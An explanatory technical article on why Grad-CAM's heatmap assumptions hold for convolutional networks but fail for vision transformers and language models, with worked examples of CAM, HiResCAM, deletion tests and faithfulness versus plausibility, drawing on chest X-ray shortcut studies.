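# Why Grad-CAM does not carry over to transformers and language models, and what attention-based and Shapley methods offer instead

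## Attribution, convolutional networks and transformers

An attribution is a set of scores, one for each part of a model's input, that measure how much each part contributed to one output. The parts might be the pixels or regions of a photograph, or the words of a sentence. The output is a single number, such as an image classifier's score for the class "pneumonia" on one X-ray. For images, people usually draw the scores as a heatmap, a layer of colour over the picture that is brightest where the image raised the output most.

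Grad-CAM is one of the most widely used ways to draw such a heatmap. Its inventors built it for convolutional neural networks, which dominated image recognition through the 2010s. Language models and many newer image classifiers are transformers, which move information around differently. A formula that is meaningful in one architecture may therefore have a different meaning, or none, in the other.

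### What attributions are for

Chest X-rays are the standard example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on scans from different hospital systems. Pneumonia labels were far more common in scans from Mount Sinai Hospital (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) (1.2%). A network trained on both sets reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same two places. AUC is the chance that a random positive scan scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On scans from Indiana, which were not used in training, the network's AUC fell to 0.815.

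A network could get much of the high score without using the lungs at all, since ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH scans by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained only to identify the hospital a scan came from, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images. Its heatmaps were brightest on a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to show left and right. Other parts of the image also identified the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH scans, an average of 35.7 of the heatmap's 49 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

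DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found the same kind of marker highlighted in the heatmaps of COVID-19 classifiers. They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative scan. The style of marker common among positive scans raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. Swapping random pieces of the same size had a smaller effect. The swap is better evidence than the heatmap because it measured how changing the input affected the prediction.

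### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer consists of small filters, which are grids of learned numbers, often 3 × 3. The layer slides each filter over the image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so a filter shaped like a vertical edge gives a large sum wherever the image has one. The sums from one filter form a grid called a feature map, and a layer with 64 filters produces 64 maps, or channels. The network then applies a non-linear function to the maps, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The next layer slides its own filters over the whole stack of maps.

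Each value in a feature map therefore depends on a bounded region of the image, its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width of that region for a plain stack of $L$ layers, where layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ and moves them $s_l$ positions at a time (the stride):

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Three 3 × 3 layers with stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7, so one value at the top depends on a 7 × 7 pixel square. If the first layer moves two pixels at a time, the sum becomes 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11. A companion formula gives the coordinates of the region, so we can trace a position deep in the network back to a specific rectangle of the picture.

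Strides above 1 also shrink the grid. The network that Zech and colleagues used turns a scan of 224 × 224 pixels into feature maps of 7 × 7 at its last convolutional layer, so neighbouring positions there correspond to places 32 pixels apart in the scan. The network's spatial hierarchy is this series of increasingly coarse grids, in which each position still corresponds to a known region of the scan.

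The rectangle is an outer limit on which pixels can influence a unit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured each pixel's influence by taking the gradient, which is how much the unit's value changes when the pixel changes slightly. The influence follows roughly a bell curve, because central pixels have many paths through the layers to the unit and pixels near the edge have few. With $n$ layers, the full receptive field grows in proportion to $n$, but the part with real influence grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, at least in the simplified networks for which they proved it. Training widens that part somewhat. This concentration mostly helps heatmaps, because a deep unit whose receptive field covers most of the image may still respond mainly to what lies near the centre of that field.

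### Transformers

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector of 512 numbers in the base model. It adds a second vector to encode the token's position in the sequence, because nothing else in the design represents word order. Each token then has a single vector, which every layer updates.

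The first half of a layer is attention, which mixes information between positions. From each token's vector the layer computes three shorter ones by multiplying with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides each result by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key. A softmax then turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The shares are the attention weights, and the result for the token is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

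$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

If one token in a three-token input has scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0 with the three tokens, the softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result is the sum of the three tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The dot products are divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because they tend to be large for long vectors, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large values push the softmax into a range where gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

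A layer computes attention several times in parallel, and each computation, called a head, has its own matrices. The base model has eight heads per layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each, and another matrix combines their results. So even within one layer, the attention between two tokens has a separate value for each head.

The second half of the layer is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. It expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, applies ReLU and compresses it back to 512. Each half has a residual connection, which adds the half's input to its output. A token's new vector is therefore its old one plus what that half computed, apart from a rescaling (layer normalisation) that some designs apply before each half and others after it. Unlike a convolution, attention can connect the two ends of a sequence in one layer.

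This leaves one vector per token at the top, and there are two common ways to turn these vectors into an answer.

A classifier can use an extra token that doesn't stand for any word. BERT, a text model, puts this token, called [CLS], at the front of its input. In each layer, attention adds information from the other tokens to the [CLS] vector. A final classification step then turns that vector into one logit per class, which is a raw score that a softmax can convert into a probability. The other tokens can therefore affect the logits only through attention.

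A language model predicts the next token from the last position. During training it must not have access to the tokens it is supposed to predict, so a causal mask sets every attention score that links a token to a later one to minus infinity before the softmax. The corresponding attention weights become exactly zero, so each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Only the last position has access to the whole text so far. Its final vector gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

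### Vision transformers

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied this design to images with as few changes as they could. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ in patches of side $P$ gives $HW/P^2$ of them. For 224 × 224 pixels and patches of 16 that is 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens, and the [CLS] token borrowed from BERT brings the total to 197. A patch in three colours holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which one learned matrix turns into the token's vector. The model adds a learned position vector and passes the sequence through layers of the form

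$$z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$$

where MSA is attention with several heads, MLP the feed-forward network, LN layer normalisation, and the "$+\,z$" and "$+\,z'$" are the residual connections. The classification head takes only the final [CLS] vector as its input.

A vision transformer (ViT) must learn locality, which a convolutional network has built into every layer. At the start of training, its position vectors carry no information about where a patch sits in two dimensions. Its patch grid also doesn't get coarser in later layers as a convolutional network's does, with 196 patch tokens in both the first and last layers. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found that even in the lowest layers of well-trained ViTs, some heads attend to nearby patches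 while others attend across the whole image. A program can still easily produce a heatmap at any depth by arranging the 196 vectors in a 14 × 14 grid and colouring it in.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the deletion test

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, describe a case where a striking attention map is hard to interpret. In 62% of 200 chest X-rays, one of their ViT's 144 heads attended much more to the top-left corner, where hospitals stamp text, than to the lungs. When they painted over the text with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected scans. But when they switched the head off in a version of the model trained for diagnosis, only 5.0% of predictions changed, and the rate was no higher for the affected scans (4.9%) than for the rest (5.2%). Switching off three such heads at once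 gave the same pattern. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many other heads carry the same signal, but the results are equally consistent with a classifier that made little use of the corner text.

A map of this kind is not guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and a plausible one as one that convinces people. They show how far the two can differ with an invented system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Human judges can therefore measure only plausibility, since anyone who already knew what the model had used would not need the explanation.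 Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about some inputs.

Agreement with experts measures plausibility, and medical studies often report it. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, checked whether the brightest point of a Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the outline that radiologists had drawn around a finding. It did for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a ViT, compared with 88.8% for points that radiologists marked themselves. A miss does not prove a heatmap wrong, because if a classifier relied on the corner marker, a correct heatmap should be bright in that corner. Plausible heatmaps also did not pick out the correct predictions. The researchers scored how tightly each heatmap concentrated on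 the chest and added that score to an error detector based on the model's confidence, but the detector's AUC never rose by more than 0.011.

One can test an attribution's faithfulness without human judges by removing the parts it ranks highest and running the model again. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) turned this into the deletion test, which removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest and plots the model's probability for the class against the share of the image removed. If the highest-scoring pixels are the ones the model used, the curve drops early and the area under it is small.

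Suppose one quarter of a scan contains a hospital marker, another contains a lesion, and the other two contain nothing of note. The classifier's score for "pneumonia" is 0.90. One attribution ranks the marker first, then the lesion, then the two empty quarters. Another ranks the lesion first, then an empty quarter, then the marker.

| Share of scan removed | Score, marker ranked first | Score, lesion ranked first |
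|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

To get the area, average the scores at the two ends of each step, add the four averages and multiply by the step width. The first attribution gets 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.275, and the second gets 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.40 + 0.10) = 0.525. The first is more faithful by the deletion test and is the one that would alert a hospital to the problem, although a radiologist would find the second heatmap far more sensible.

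Differences between real methods are smaller. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues measured an average area of 0.1232 for Grad-CAM with a standard convolutional network, and 0.1076 for their own method, RISE, which blanks out random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the results. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) reports that one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples changes class once about 4% of the pixels are deleted. Deleted pixels are overwritten with a constant value. Petsiuk and colleagues chose this over blurring because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings, though a blank area may itself act as evidence for some class.

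## What Grad-CAM computes and what its map assumes

Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping (CAM), a method for convolutional networks whose final layers have a particular structure. In those networks, CAM divides the class score exactly among the positions of the last feature maps. Grad-CAM applies almost the same formula to networks with other final layers, where the division is no longer exact.

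### Class activation mapping

In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) designed CAM for networks that apply global average pooling after the last convolutional layer. Pooling replaces each feature map with its average value. A linear classifier then computes the score for a class as a weighted sum of these averages, using learned weights.

Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of positions in the grid, and $w^c_k$ the classifier's weight for channel $k$ and class $c$. The score is

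$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The order of two finite sums makes no difference, so we can swap them:

$$y^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M^c_{ij}$ is the class activation map. Each position contributes $M^c_{ij}/Z$ to the score, and the contributions add up to exactly $y^c$. If the classifier has a bias, it adds the same constant to the class's score for every image. This constant does not depend on position, so the map can leave it out.

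To draw the heatmap, Zhou and colleagues stretch this small grid to the size of the image. Each class has its own weights, so each has its own map. In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was bright over the round upper part, and the map for "palace" was bright over the flat lower part.

Many networks don't end in pooling. VGG-16, a standard image classifier of the time, ends in several fully connected layers, where every output has a separate weight for every input. To use CAM on it, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new convolutional layer, pooling and a linear classifier, then trained the modified network further on 1.3 million images. The network's classification error on ImageNet rose from 31.2% to 33.4%.

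They also removed some late layers to get a finer grid. GoogLeNet, which already ends in pooling, has a final grid of 7 × 7. A version with late layers removed, leaving a 14 × 14 grid, located objects more accurately (43.0% error against 49.3%, with five guesses allowed) but named them somewhat less accurately.

### Grad-CAM's two formulas

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by computing the channel weights from gradients. At each position, Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the logit for class $c$ with respect to the value of channel $k$ there. It averages these gradients over all positions, which gives one weight per channel:

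$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and applies a ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

One forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass supply everything in the two formulas.

CAM is the special case of Grad-CAM for networks that end in average pooling and a linear classifier. Raising $A^k_{ij}$ by a small amount raises the channel's average by $1/Z$ of that amount, so the gradient is $w^c_k/Z$ at every position. Grad-CAM averages these identical gradients, which gives $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k/Z$. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is the CAM map divided by $Z$, and rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 removes this constant.

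A grid of 2 × 2 is enough to check this by hand. Suppose the last layer has two channels with the values

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the classifier's score is three times the mean of channel 1 minus the mean of channel 2. The means are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The gradient is 3/4 everywhere in channel 1 and −1/4 everywhere in channel 2. The weighted sum is

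$$\tfrac{3}{4}A^1 - \tfrac{1}{4}A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top left contributed 3 and the bottom right −0.5, which add up to the full score of 2.5. The ReLU then sets the −0.5 to zero, so the finished map adds up to 3 instead of 2.5.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the evidence for a class, since they expected negative regions to belong to other classes in the picture. Removing the ReLU raised their error at locating objects from 59.65% to 74.98%. A user can see the evidence against a class by reversing the sign of the gradients, which in the example would leave 0.5 at the bottom right and zero at the top left.

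Rescaling also discards the map's absolute scale. If both classifier weights in the example were a hundred times smaller, the score would be 0.025 and the heatmap would look the same. A bright spot therefore marks the strongest region in that one map, even if the overall evidence for the class is weak.

In an unmodified VGG-16, the gradient varies between positions and depends on the image. Selvaraju and colleagues call $\alpha^c_k$ a "partial linearization" of the layers above the feature maps, meaning that it approximates those layers as a weighted sum for small changes around this input. The weighted map therefore no longer has to add up to the logit, even before the ReLU.

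### The first results

The original paper tested Grad-CAM mainly on locating objects. In the ImageNet localisation task, a system must name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of each heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. With one guess per image, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 had an error of 56.51%, against 57.20% for CAM on the rebuilt version. With five guesses, CAM had the lower error, at 45.14% against 46.41% for Grad-CAM.

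These figures come from two different classifiers, and a wrong class counts as an error even if the box is right. CAM's rebuilt network misclassified 33.40% of the images, and the original network, which Grad-CAM used, misclassified 30.38%. Among the images that each network classified correctly, CAM's box was right for 64.3% and Grad-CAM's for 62.5%. Grad-CAM's lead with one guess therefore came from its better classifier. In practice, Grad-CAM's advantage was that it produced maps of about the same quality from a network people already had.

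A good box is also evidence only that the map is plausible. To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of each image and measured how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 images, the Grad-CAM map's rank correlation with these changes was weak, at 0.254, but higher than the 0.208 for CAM and the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a method that traces gradients back to single pixels.

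The paper also describes using heatmaps to find a fault in a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search. The heatmaps were bright on faces and hair, and the researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They retrained the model with more female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, and accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The heatmaps helped the researchers decide what to check, but the retraining is stronger evidence that the first model had relied on gender.

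### Four premises

The formulas produce a grid of numbers for any layer whose values form a grid. For that grid to show which parts of the input raised the score, four premises have to hold:

1. A position in the chosen layer stands for a known region of the input.
2. We can average a channel's gradient over positions without losing anything that matters.
3. The output depends on those positions through the chosen layer, so their gradients are not zero.
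4. There is one output to explain and one fixed grid to explain it on.

Zhou and colleagues rely on the first premise when they enlarge the map to the size of the image, because they reason that each unit responds to a pattern inside its receptive field. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because it has the most abstract features that still have a position. Fully connected layers lose the spatial arrangement. Maps from earlier layers located objects less well in their tests.

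Pooling guarantees the second premise at the last convolutional layer because it gives every position in a channel the same gradient. Networks that end differently may not satisfy the premise.

The third premise is easy to overlook in a convolutional classifier, where all information from the image passes through the last convolutional layer on its way to the score. A classifier that bases its prediction on a separate [CLS] token can violate it. Even in a convolutional network, the gradient can be zero at a position that matters. Suppose the score rises with a feature's value until that value reaches 1, then stays flat. If the value is 2, the feature produced the whole score, but changing the value slightly doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero and Grad-CAM leaves the position dark. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026),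 a review of 57 papers on CAM methods, lists this problem, called saturation, among Grad-CAM's main limitations.

As for the fourth premise, a gradient needs a single number to start from, but that number doesn't have to be a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to an image-captioning model, using the log probability of the whole caption as the output. In another test, they asked a model what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for "red" was bright on the hydrant's lower part, and the map for "yellow" was bright on its cap. Each map explained one answer, and both used the same grid from the image.

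### When gradients cancel

Averaging the gradient can go wrong even in a convolutional network. Suppose a network has no pooling and connects its last feature maps directly to one fully connected layer, so each position has its own weight. One channel responds to blue. Blue at the top of the picture suggests sky and counts for the class, while blue at the bottom suggests water and counts against it. On a 2 × 2 grid, let the channel's value be 5 at the top left, where the weight is +1, and 1 at the bottom right, where the weight is −1. The other two weights are 0.

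The score is 5 − 1 = 4. The gradients are +1 and −1 at the two positions that affect the score, so their average is zero. Grad-CAM therefore multiplies the whole channel by zero and produces a blank map, although the entire score came from this channel.

Averaging the gradients can also make Grad-CAM highlight a position that contributes nothing to the score. Suppose the same channel has a value of 1 at both the top left and the bottom right, and the weight is 4 at the top left and 0 everywhere else. The score of 4 then comes entirely from the top left, but the average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM colours both positions equally.

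Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, fix this by leaving out the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

HiResCAM gives 5 and −1 in the first example, and 4 and 0 in the second. In both examples, the values add up to the score. Like Grad-CAM, HiResCAM then applies a ReLU for display.

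Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights only relevant positions in any convolutional network that ends in a single fully connected layer, as long as it is applied at the last convolutional layer. In such a network, the gradient at a position is the classifier's weight there, so multiplying it by the position's value gives exactly the term that the network adds to the score. The proof doesn't cover earlier layers or networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. For those, Draelos and Carin say that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM is guaranteed to highlight only relevant positions.

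CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer of networks that end in pooling, such as the standard versions of ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet. These are among the most common convolutional classifiers, so the cancellation problem doesn't arise in many ordinary uses of Grad-CAM.

Draelos and Carin had to build networks on which Grad-CAM and HiResCAM could differ. They removed the pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, gave each a single fully connected layer, and trained both on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlines for 20 kinds of object. They then measured the distance between each heatmap and the true contributions of the positions. HiResCAM's distance was 0, as the proof guarantees. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes.

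Grad-CAM's heatmaps nevertheless matched the objects slightly better than HiResCAM's. The researchers turned each heatmap into an outline, then divided the area it shared with the object's true outline by the total area the two covered. On the ResNet, the mean overlap was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet, it was 29.4% for Grad-CAM and 28.9% for HiResCAM.

They also showed crowd workers pairs of heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, for 250 combinations of image and class, and collected 3,750 judgements. Workers chose Grad-CAM's highlight more often than HiResCAM's as the smoother one for all 20 classes, as more focused on the object for 18, and as bigger for 16. For sofas, 80% of answers chose Grad-CAM as more focused and 13% chose HiResCAM.

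So the less faithful method looked more convincing. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging spreads the highlighted area beyond the positions the network used, which often happens to cover more of the object. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they reject agreement with human judgement as a measure of faithfulness.

The same spreading could mislead a doctor. Draelos and Carin give examples from a chest CT network in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung findings. On the same network and scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Because the examples were selected, they show that the problem occurs in medical images but not how often.

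### Heat where the network has no access

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested for misplaced heat on a network that could not use part of the image. They took a version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14 × 14 positions. Before training it on ImageNet, they fixed all the weights for the bottom nine rows at zero in the first fully connected layer, so nothing from those rows could reach the score.

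Some pixels near the bottom of the image still affect the upper rows because receptive fields overlap. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the connections back through the layers and found that the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, had no influence. The network still classified images reasonably well. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.0% of test images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the block.

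They then made two sets of 100 images, each image showing one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the blocked strip. For the first set, STACK-MIX, they joined pieces of two ImageNet photographs. For the second, STACK-GEN, they had an image generator draw one animal above another. They measured the size of the heatmap inside the blocked strip as a percentage of the size of the whole heatmap, defining size as the square root of the sum of squared values. A correct heatmap scores 0, and an evenly bright one would score about 49, because the strip covers 24% of the heatmap and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49.

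| Method | Source of the channel weights | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Score-CAM | score when the feature map serves as a mask on the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | fall in score when the channel is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | main pattern shared by the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | separate gradient for each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

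Grad-CAM put less heat in the strip than an even map would have, but far more than zero, because it gives each channel a single weight. That weight is the channel's average gradient over all rows. The gradient is exactly zero in the nine blocked rows, but the five open rows make the average non-zero, and Grad-CAM applies it to the whole channel. If a channel responds to fur, the heatmap lights up wherever there is fur, including on the animal in the strip.

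Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use no gradients and had nearly the same fault. Both measure how useful a channel is by running the network again, but they still give each channel one weight for the whole grid. The way to solve this problem is therefore to weight each position separately, not to find better channel weights. LayerCAM also weights positions separately, using only the positive gradients, so at the last layer it should leave the blocked rows dark as well, though Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test it.

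They also proved a version of the result for a much simpler, untrained network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer. If the linear layer takes no input from the lower half of the feature maps and there are more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is still positive over every part of the lower half that isn't black. With random weights, the weighted sum at a position is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average is positive. We can infer little about trained networks from this theorem, so the experiment matters more.

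The test is deliberately hard on Grad-CAM. Few real networks have a large part of their input blocked, and the images place an animal exactly where Grad-CAM will wrongly show heat. A network that ends in pooling can't have this fault at its last layer, since all positions there carry equal weight. Still, the result shows that heat on a region doesn't prove the network used it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes a common check in which researchers randomise a model's weights and look for changes in the map, so that check doesn't catch the problem.

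### What a grid position covers

HiResCAM scored 0 in this experiment, but its map still had an error. It was blank over the lowest 61% of the image, although only the lowest 24% had no influence on the prediction. The pixels in between, more than a third of the image, could change the prediction because they were in the receptive fields of the open rows above them.

When a 14 × 14 grid is stretched over a 224 × 224 image, each position covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels, but its receptive field is usually much larger. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that in the worst case a CAM heatmap can entirely miss the pixel responsible for a prediction, because that pixel lies inside the position's receptive field but outside its square. In that case, the contributions are correct for positions in the feature maps, and the error comes from stretching the grid over the image.

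Training doesn't necessarily correct this. The textbook explains that a model trained with a label for every pixel has to make each position represent mainly what lies beneath it. A classifier trained with one label per image doesn't have to do this. Its heatmaps depend instead on the tendency of central pixels to have the most influence within a receptive field, a tendency that Luo and colleagues measured.

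*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) builds that tendency into the heatmap. It replaces the usual stretching, which blends only neighbouring grid values, with a bell curve as wide as the area that actually influences a position. Each pixel then receives heat from all the positions it could have affected, and more from nearer ones. The heatmap becomes blurrier, but the blur reflects how precisely a position in the last layer can be tied to a place in the image.

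Most later methods changed the channel weights. In their review, Eshghi and colleagues describe CAM methods as variations on one formula, a weighted sum of feature maps followed by a function such as ReLU. Grad-CAM++ gives more weight to positive gradients, and ShapleyCAM uses both first and second derivatives. Eshghi and colleagues conclude that no weighting rule yet guarantees faithfulness and high resolution with little computation across different kinds of model.

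## Applying the Grad-CAM formula to a vision transformer

Applying the Grad-CAM formula to the last layer of a standard ViT produces a blank map for every image and every class. That layer seems a natural choice because it outputs a 14 × 14 grid of patch vectors, and Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer for Grad-CAM.

### Why the final layer gives a blank map

Let $z_{\text{cls}}$ and $z_1, \dots, z_{196}$ be the vectors after the last layer. The classifier computes the logit for class $c$ from the [CLS] vector alone:

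$$y^c = w_c^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(z_{\text{cls}}) + b_c$$

Layer normalisation rescales each token using only that token's own numbers, so it doesn't bring the patches in. No patch vector appears in the formula, and changing one leaves the logit as it was:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial z_i} = 0 \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 196$$

Grad-CAM's 768 channel weights are averages of these gradients, so they are all zero and the map is blank. HiResCAM also produces a blank map, because it multiplies each value by a gradient of zero.

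This violates premise 3, which requires the output to depend on the chosen positions through the chosen layer. The patches affected the answer only earlier, when the [CLS] token attended to them. Cheng et al. (2025) point out that the final patch vectors are also untrained, since the classifier takes only the [CLS] token.

The last patch vectors that can still change the score, and so can have nonzero gradients, are the ones that enter the last layer's attention step. The feed-forward network after that step processes each position separately, so nothing can pass from a patch to the [CLS] token there. Gradients at the patch positions are therefore still zero at both the network's output and its input. They are also zero for what attention adds to each patch, because that addition stays at the patch's own position. In this layer, patches affect the [CLS] token only inside the attention step,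 through their keys and values.

### The usual remedy

Software libraries apply Grad-CAM at that point. MMClassification's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, the documentation of an image-classification library, suggests "layers.11.ln1" as the target layer for a ViT. The numbering starts from zero, so this is the first layer normalisation in the twelfth and last transformer layer, just before attention.

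The program drops the [CLS] token and arranges the remaining tokens in a grid, with tokens 1 to 14 in the top row, tokens 15 to 28 in the next row, and so on. The 768 numbers in each token's vector serve as the channels. The original Grad-CAM formula then runs without further changes and usually gives a map that is not blank.

The remedy assumes that each token still represents its own patch after eleven layers of attention (premise 1), which the next section discusses. It also assumes that averaging the gradients over the patches loses nothing important (premise 2), but the attention formula shows that averaging can lose something important.

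Let $u_i$ be the normalised vector of patch $i$, and let $a_i$ be the attention weight that the [CLS] token gives it in a single head. If the attention weights are held fixed, the gradient of the score with respect to $u_i$ is $a_i g$, where the vector $g$ is the same for every patch. To a first approximation, patch $i$ therefore contributes $a_i\, g^{\top}u_i$ to the score. Grad-CAM replaces each $a_i$ with the average $\bar a$, so its heatmap shows $\bar a\, g^{\top}u_i$ at patch $i$.

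Suppose two patches each have a value of 2 in one channel, $g$ is 1, and the [CLS] token gives the patches attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The patches contribute 1.8 and 0.2. Their gradients are 0.9 and 0.1, which average to 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both patches a value of 1. Averaging discards the difference between the attention weights, which determine how much of each patch's content reaches the classifier.

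A real layer has many heads, and its attention weights change when a patch vector changes. The change in attention weights adds a second term to each head's gradient, but that term is also proportional to $a_i$, so the average removes the same information. Multiplying each patch vector by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, gives the correct 1.8 and 0.2 in the example.

### Six tensors and two kinds of weight

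The input to attention is only one of the tensors (arrays of numbers) that could serve as the feature map. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six in each layer. The sizes below are for ViT-B/16, a standard model with twelve layers of twelve heads each. The last column follows from the argument above.

| Tensor | Size | What a map of it would show | Gradients at patch positions in the last layer |
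|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised tokens before attention | 197 × 768 | patches whose vectors contain features that raise the score | not zero |
| Attention matrices | 197 × 197 per head | patches from which the [CLS] token takes content | zero except in the [CLS] row |
| Head outputs | 197 × 64 per head | positions that have received such features through attention | zero |
| Normalised tokens before the feed-forward network | 197 × 768 | positions that hold such features after attention | zero |
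| Feed-forward outputs | 197 × 768 | positions where the feed-forward network added such features | zero |
| Residual outputs | 197 × 768 | positions where such features have accumulated over all layers so far | zero |

A head output at patch 50 is a weighted sum of value vectors from the whole image. If the head copied the content of patch 3 to patch 50, a map of head outputs would be bright at patch 50 rather than at patch 3, where the content came from. Wall and colleagues warn that such maps may be less tied to location. They describe the normalised tokens before attention as free of information from other patches, but this is true only in the first layer. By the twelfth layer, those tokens have been through eleven rounds of attention.

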